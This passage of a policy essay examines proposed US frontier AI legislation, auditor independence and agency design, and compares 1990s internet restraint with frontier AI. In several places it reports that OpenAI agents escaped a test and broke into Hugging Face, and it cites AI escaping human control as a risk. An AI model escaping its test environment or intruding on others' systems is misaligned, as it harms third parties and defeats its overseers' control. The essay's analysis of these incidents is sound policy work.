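Some of the bill's provisions do counter this. A verifier could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, so verifiers would have a reason to report problems. The department could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and the GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were independent, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the bill removes nearly all risk of lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed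 verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and a business could not sue at all, however much money it had lost. Perhaps nobody would take the job without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt a small firm, but this protection is very broad.

There is good evidence that who pays an auditor matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking would do less for AI, because catastrophic risk is harder to check than pollution, which a second auditor can measure at the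 same chimney. Random assignment and a common fund should still help. Congress would probably have to write them into the bill, because the present text requires the developer to hire a verifier, and after *Loper Bright* a court might not let the department choose one instead.

The duty to hire a verifier would start only a year after the department had licensed one with room for a client, so it would never start if the department licensed none. The White House has moved faster, without a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Developers are therefore choosing auditors before Congress has passed any rules on who qualifies.

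### What a statute can protect

The Cyber Safety Review Board is the usual example of the risk to bodies that Congress has not written into law. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the next year on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. In 2024 the board explained how Chinese hackers had read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members by memo while they were investigating another Chinese operation, against telephone companies. The administration did not need Congress's approval because the board existed only by executive order.

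CAISSI could end the same way. A House committee approved a bill by Obernolte in June 2026 that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Statutes now protect agency heads from being fired much less than they used to. In June 2026, in a case about a Federal Trade Commission member whom President Trump had dismissed, the Supreme Court ended the rules that kept presidents from firing such officials without cause. Congress can still create an office, give it duties and make it publish its findings, but it cannot guarantee that the office's head will keep the job. The head of an office inside Congress is more secure. The head of the GAO serves for 15 years, and the law gives the president no power to fire that official.

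The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive accident reports and license verifiers. In the July text, the Secretary of Commerce appoints this official, with no Senate vote and no fixed term. Lori Trahan's revised November version would require Senate confirmation, so a nominee would have to answer questions in public about past work for AI companies. The president could still fire the official, but would need the Senate's approval for a permanent successor. Requiring confirmation would also delay appointments, and CAISI has already gone months without a permanent director even though that post needs no Senate vote.

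Under the July text, the Secretary alone could order a company to stop developing or using a dangerous model in an emergency. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the technical advice. The Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment first, but only if the department had already published methods for making one, so CAISSI's silence since the summer has some legal importance.

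The July text also provides no general budget for the Under Secretary, only a fee to cover the cost of registering developers. Congress closed the OTA by defunding it but never repealed the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, which created it. Takano's *Amendment to H.R. 4364* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) therefore only needed to request $6 million to carry out the act.

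## Does the case for restraint carry over from the internet to frontier AI?

Opponents of a strong federal office for AI often cite the 1990s. Jonathan Spalter, who heads the broadband trade association USTelecom, makes the popular version of this argument in Fierce Network's *30 years ago, the US chose restraint. We should do it again*. He writes that Congress barely mentioned the internet in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 because members knew they could not predict it, and that this restraint helped fuel the internet economy. This is partly wrong, because the act banned indecent material online and the restraint came from the Supreme Court, which struck down the ban. The rest of the argument depends on two separate claims, that the internet grew because government held back and that frontier AI resembles the internet closely enough for the same policy to work.

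### The 1997 framework

The Clinton White House set out the policy in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* on July 1, 1997, five days after the Supreme Court's ruling. The *Framework* said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online business. Where governments had to act, the law should be predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. Officials should not assume that rules for telephones, radio and television would fit the internet, and any rules for the internet should be consistent across borders. Clinton told agency heads to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

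The officials favored restraint mainly because the technology was changing quickly. They expected regulations to be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially rules tied to a particular technology. On electronic payments, for example, they preferred to watch experiments case by case because the technology was changing too fast to write a suitable policy in time.

Admirers of the framework tend to leave out its conditions. On privacy, the Clinton White House said it would reconsider its restraint if companies failed to regulate themselves, and it warned that government might have to act on data collected from children. Fifteen months later, after the FTC surveyed websites, Congress passed the children's privacy act. The White House intervened on other subjects, seeking strong copyright treaties, equal access to telephone networks, and encryption products from which investigators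 could recover the keys. Spalter names no condition under which government should reconsider its restraint toward AI.

### Did restraint make the internet grow?

Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, gives the best legal argument that law helped create Silicon Valley. He argues that American judges and legislators actively reduced the risks of running an internet company, mainly through Section 230 and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and mostly declined to regulate the new risks those companies created, such as the loss of privacy. He calls this "a kind of cobbled industrial policy" and compares it to the way 19th-century courts, according to the historian Morton Horwitz, bent liability rules in favor of industry at the expense of poorer people.

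Investors are central to the argument. Chander imagines a venture capital firm around 2005 considering a start-up that loses money but has millions of users sharing photos and videos. If courts could make the start-up pay for everything its users copied, or order it to check every post, the firm could lose its whole investment to a lawsuit. American law made that unlikely. In Japan the risk seemed serious enough that Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside the country, for fear that copyright law made search engines illegal. (Google helped pay for Chander's research, which he discloses.)

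The Japanese example is weaker than it looks, because people in Japan could still use both search engines. The law may have hurt Japanese start-ups more, since they could not move abroad as easily. South Korea is a harder case for Chander, who counts it among the strict countries, because the Korean company Naver led Google in Korean search for most of the past two decades. China controls online speech far more tightly and still produced Alibaba and Tencent, partly by keeping American rivals out. So a country can produce large internet companies without regulatory restraint, although few have a market the size of China's.

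The number of websites was already growing rapidly before the framework appeared and before the *Zeran* ruling established how broad Section 230 was, so those measures cannot explain the first boom. They could explain the later success of companies built on users' posts, such as YouTube and Facebook, which is Chander's main emphasis.

Public money helps explain the first internet boom. The Defense Department paid for ARPANET, and researchers at the University of Illinois wrote the Mosaic browser with federal support. Larry Page and Sergey Brin began the work that became Google on a Stanford project that the National Science Foundation helped fund. But Europe had publicly funded research too, including the work at CERN, near Geneva, where Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web. Something other than research money must therefore explain why the major internet companies emerged in the United States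 and not in Europe.

Market size and capital are more plausible explanations for American success. A new American company could sell to about 270 million people in one language and one currency, while the European Union had 15 member countries and 11 official languages. American venture capital firms invested roughly $100 billion in 2000, several times as much as European ones. Chander replies that money and universities explain why Silicon Valley did better than other parts of the United States, but not why other countries had no equivalent. But capital could help explain that too, since other countries had less venture capital. The effects of capital and lenient law are also hard to separate, because by Chander's own reasoning the law made investors more willing to invest. Stone (2021), in *The Legal and Institutional Foundations of Silicon Valley's Technological Innovation*, reviews the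 research and finds that scholars name four main factors, including business culture and close ties to research universities.

The story of restraint fits open networks least well. CERN gave the Web's software away, and anyone could build on the Web's standards. W3C (1997), a note by the body that sets those standards, likened the framework's principles to its own. But most people reached the Web over a telephone line owned by a monopoly. The FCC kept the telephone companies from charging extra for internet calls on local lines, as Reed Hundt, its chairman from 1993 to 1997, describes in an essay for *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, 2026). Up to 5,000 small companies were soon selling dial-up access, and in December 1996 America Online offered unlimited use for $19.95 a month. In much of Europe, people still paid for local calls by the minute.

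The FCC's rules also made telephone companies pay access providers for the calls those providers received, which Hundt describes as a subsidy. Mark Jamison, who edited the collection, disagrees with Hundt about most regulation but agrees that the FCC helped the Web flourish by leaving data services unregulated while requiring telephone carriers to open their lines to those services, though he calls the effect unintended. Restraint toward internet companies thus worked together with firm rules for the telephone companies whose lines they used.

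John Mayo, an economist at Georgetown University, warns in the same collection that isolating the effects of the 1996 act is "difficult, if not impossible", because technology and demand were changing at the same time. Prices fell and telecommunications companies have invested $2.2 trillion since 1996, but he cannot say whether consumers would have done even better without the act. The effects of restraint in general are also hard to isolate. Lenient liability and copyright law probably did a good deal to help companies that depend on users' posts, but probably had little to do with how quickly Americans first got online.

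### What Europe did instead

Europe legislated earlier and more broadly on privacy. Its 1995 data protection directive required companies to have a legal ground for using personal data and every member country to have an independent regulator. It also barred companies from sending data to countries without adequate protection. The 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce raised the concern that this would interrupt business across the Atlantic. The US and EU agreed on an arrangement for data transfers in 2000, but the EU's highest court struck it down in 2015 and its replacement in 2020.

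On liability, Europe was much closer to the United States. The e-commerce directive of 2000 gave hosts conditional protection, barred governments from making them monitor everything, and let online businesses mostly follow the law of their home country. In his introduction, Chander blames privacy and copyright law for holding back European start-ups, and adds strict liability only when he discusses Asia. So if law explains the gap with Europe, most of the explanation must lie in privacy and copyright.

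The best direct evidence on privacy comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide sales. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that about a third of the available apps disappeared and new ones arrived at half the previous rate. That is a large loss, although some of those apps presumably depended on data that the law was meant to protect. These findings are weak evidence about the 1990s, when enforcement was light and American companies were already pulling ahead.

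In a 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, blamed the gap on regulation, but also on a fragmented market and a shortage of money for growing companies. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that became worth over $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. These moves do not show which cause matters most, because a founder who moves for American investors and customers may also be glad to escape European law.

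Mobile phones don't fit the case for restraint well. In 1987 European governments reserved frequencies for a common digital standard, GSM, whereas the FCC later let American companies choose their own. In 2000 the United States had about 39 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, while Britain, Finland and Italy each had more than 70. Hundt presents the American choice as a success, but he shows only that the United States was far above the world average. Europe's advantage did not last into the smartphone era, but a technology that governments had picked did very well for about a decade.

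The European laws also lasted. The 1995 directive survived for 23 years, and the GDPR kept most of its principles. The Digital Services Act of 2022 amended the e-commerce directive mainly by adding duties for platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, such as yearly assessments of the risks their services create. A more specific rule, a 2009 amendment about storing information on people's devices, aged worse. It led to Europe's cookie banners, which many users click away without reading. The 1997 prediction that rules would be obsolete on arrival was right about some narrow rules but wrong about broad principles.

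### What people who know the record advise

Hundt wants Congress to create a bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Commission. He gives nine reasons, from job losses to competition with China, and the most persuasive is that nobody in government now has the job of considering these issues together. His evidence is the FCC, which by May 1997 had finished the more than 100 rulemakings and other actions that the 1996 act required. Congress had written deadlines into the act at the agency's request so that commissioners could not stall. Hundt is judging his own agency, but he is frank about what his generation missed, including the harm from Section 230, the dominance of a few platforms, and the size of the stock market boom.

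Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took part in the debates over the act as a Heritage Foundation analyst and remembers the FCC's work very differently. In his chapter of the Jamison collection, he counts 1,575 pages and 6,770 footnotes in three of its main sets of rules on local competition. Much of that work depended on the distinction between local and long-distance calls, which soon stopped mattering. He also recalls that in 1955 the FCC let AT&T block the Hush-a-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece for privacy. A federal appeals court overruled the agency the next year. In 1983 Congress put the burden of proof on anyone who opposed a new communications technology, and Thierer says the FCC mostly ignored the instruction. He would shrink or close the agency, and he especially does not want it to become a "Federal Artificial Intelligence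 Commission".

Jamison shares that fear. He argues that companies competing for customers discover which services people want, and that regulators cannot design the result in advance. Rules that sort AI by type of model, use or industry would therefore risk writing into law distinctions that are about to disappear. This is a good argument against detailed rules for AI products. It applies less well to dangers facing people who are not customers, because competition does not reveal what those people want.

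Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, agrees that legislators tend to describe the future in terms of the present. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he concludes that they should regulate how dominant companies behave instead of specifying technology. An expert agency would first ensure that rivals could get chips, cloud computing, models and distribution on fair terms. Safety audits, consumer protection and antitrust cases would follow. He puts access first because officials cannot audit what they cannot see, but this conflates inspectors' access with competitors' access. A government can let its inspectors test a model without giving competitors the right to buy it. Wider access could also make misuse easier. Wheeler allows exceptions for safety and national security, which might cover a great deal in the case of frontier models.

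All of them accept that the categories of the 1996 act failed. Jamison notes that he and Hundt share a "core diagnosis" that Congress was writing for industries that were already dissolving. They disagree on three factual questions.

Jamison credits the success of mobile phones to an act that left them largely unregulated. Hundt recalls that the FCC capped how much of the airwaves one company could buy and sold enough licenses for at least five competitors in each market. It also held the price of connecting a call to a landline to about a tenth of a cent a minute. Yet it did not set retail prices, and it overrode a California rule that would have made carriers sell service to resellers. Both accounts are largely accurate, because the agency designed the market and then left retail prices alone. Anyone who wants to treat AI like mobile phones therefore has to specify which part of that policy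 to copy.

Jamison and Wheeler also disagree about how the platforms got so big. Jamison thinks customers chose them, while Wheeler thinks the platforms closed off the openness that had let them grow. Courts have given mixed answers. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 another ruled for Meta in a separate monopoly case.

The last question is whether a commission can stay expert and independent. Hundt's commission voted nearly unanimously for four years. Thierer points to the current chairman, Brendan Carr, who has pressed broadcasters over the content of late-night shows. Thierer's argument is stronger now that a president can fire commissioners without cause, because Congress can no longer create quite the kind of agency that Hundt ran.

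In CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (2023), Michael Frank expected arguments about online speech to break up any bipartisan agreement on AI. He thought antitrust agencies already had enough legal power to act but a poor recent record in court. He noted that contracts and private settlements decide most software disputes, so judges have said little about what a careful developer owes to people who get hurt. He doubted that companies would volunteer what they know about risks, because many had joined a federal program for sharing information about cybersecurity threats but few had shared anything useful.

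Two of these lessons have held up well. Drafters of frontier AI laws have mostly avoided regulating speech, and they have made reporting serious incidents compulsory. But Frank preferred the aviation model, in which airlines and manufacturers report to Mitre, a nonprofit research organization that circulates the reports anonymously. Under the AI laws, companies report to the government, so they still have a reason to report as little as they can.

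These writers mostly know a history in which the worst mistakes led to lost money and time. Hundt's first reason for a commission includes the threat of engineered viruses and AI that escapes human control, but the FCC of the 1990s had no experience with anything like them.

### How frontier AI differs from the early internet

| Difference | The internet in the 1990s | Frontier AI in 2026 | Pushes toward |
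|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that nobody can undo | Rare at the scale of a whole society | Possible, for example through a biological weapon | Earlier action |
| Number of developers | Anyone with a cheap computer could publish | A handful of companies build the strongest models | Earlier action |
| Change during a two-year Congress | Traffic grew about fourfold | The compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 36 | More adaptable rules |
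| National security | Officials treated the internet mainly as commerce | Officials treat AI as a security matter | Neither |
| Harm already seen | Children could reach pornography for free | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | Earlier action on reporting and testing |

The case for restraint is weaker where AI could cause extreme, irreversible harm. Legislators could repair most of the legal mistakes of the 1990s. Utah repealed its digital signature law, and Congress restored the right to unlock a phone. If someone used a model to help start a pandemic, a better law afterward would not bring back the people who died. In the comparison of waiting, temporary rules and permanent rules, waiting came out best only while the possible loss was fairly small. Thierer or Jamison could answer that nobody knows whether the danger is real, and that people may also die waiting for a medicine that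 AI would have found sooner. That is a serious objection to requiring every developer to get an agency's permission, but a much weaker one to a few duties aimed at extreme harms. Most harms from AI, such as a chatbot's false accusation, are not irreversible in this sense, so irreversibility is no reason to rush laws about them.

Frontier AI has few developers, so a law can exempt the students and hobbyists whom the internet indecency ban covered, and the companies it does cover can afford lawyers and testers. The argument for sheltering an infant industry also hardly applies, since Hundt lists Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, as worth $4.5 trillion in January 2026. Both facts reduce the harm that early regulation might do. But an agency that oversees only a few companies can grow too close to them, as the FCC did when it let AT&T ban a plastic cup that attached to telephones. The number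 of developers may also rise as training gets cheaper, so an early law should not make it needlessly hard for new companies to enter.

The speed of AI development is the framework's best argument for restraint, because a detailed rule could be out of date before Congress votes on it. But the technology will probably be moving at least as fast in two years, so speed is a reason to let officials adjust the law's measurements rather than to wait. It is also a reason to hire people early. The FCC had about 2,000 employees and decades of experience, and it still took 15 months to carry out the 1996 act. A new AI office would start with far fewer people and might need longer, even if Congress gave it less to do.

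In GovCIO Media & Research's *White House AI Framework Revives Early Internet Governance Debates*, Rama Elluru of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, compares the administration's 2026 proposals for AI legislation with early internet policy. She sees the same preference for waiting, but a clearer understanding of how the technology could affect relations between countries. Tom Marlow of Dark Wolf Solutions, a technology company, argues that developers released the internet without enough security and that Congress should require it in AI from the start.

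Security concerns make it more harmful to let a dangerous model leak, which favors early rules, but also more harmful to slow American developers while Chinese ones continue. In 1997 Hundt and his colleagues helped persuade 69 countries to open their telecommunications markets together, but American officials cannot count on China to accept common AI rules now. Congress therefore cannot decide from security concerns alone when to act or how adaptable a rule should be. Those concerns also make secrecy more likely, so Congress would need outsiders with security clearances to check officials' claims, as the National Research Council's committee did on encryption.

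In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face. Advocates of waiting can no longer call AI that escapes its developer's control speculation, and now have to argue that the damage was limited. The intrusion supports immediate duties to report such incidents and to secure the places where companies test their models, but it is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Exon's blue book was also evidence of a real problem, and senators responded to it with a law that most publishers could not obey. Legislators will learn more about what to require from a detailed account of how the agents escaped than from the escape itself.

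### Arguing from famous laws

People on every side of this debate cite the same few statutes, which are famous partly because the internet succeeded. If it had stalled, hardly anyone would now treat the 1997 framework as a model. Restraint also includes laws that Congress did not pass, which leave little evidence. Thierer mentions a 1997 bill that would have kept the FCC from regulating internet services at all. The bill never advanced, so nobody knows whether it would have helped start-ups or let telephone companies squeeze them.

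Other technologies might be better guides. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs. Like frontier AI, nuclear power has few operators, matters to national security and could cause catastrophes, though it changed far more slowly. Hundt calls the agency's record mixed. Its successor did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island or the cost overruns that bankrupted the reactor builder Westinghouse. Genetic engineering is a more encouraging precedent. Scientists paused some experiments in 1974, the National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976, and officials loosened them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. But using only these cases to argue for early action would also be selective.

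The objection most weakens claims about how often something works. Nine statutes cannot show that restraint usually succeeds or that agencies usually freeze industries in place. The objection matters less for explanations of why a particular rule failed, because a law that orders people to do something they have no means of doing will fail whether or not anybody remembers it. The research on planned revision by McCray and colleagues is also less vulnerable, because they searched widely for federal programs instead of starting with famous ones. Their results are better evidence that agencies rarely plan to learn than anything Hundt or Thierer can draw from 1996 alone.
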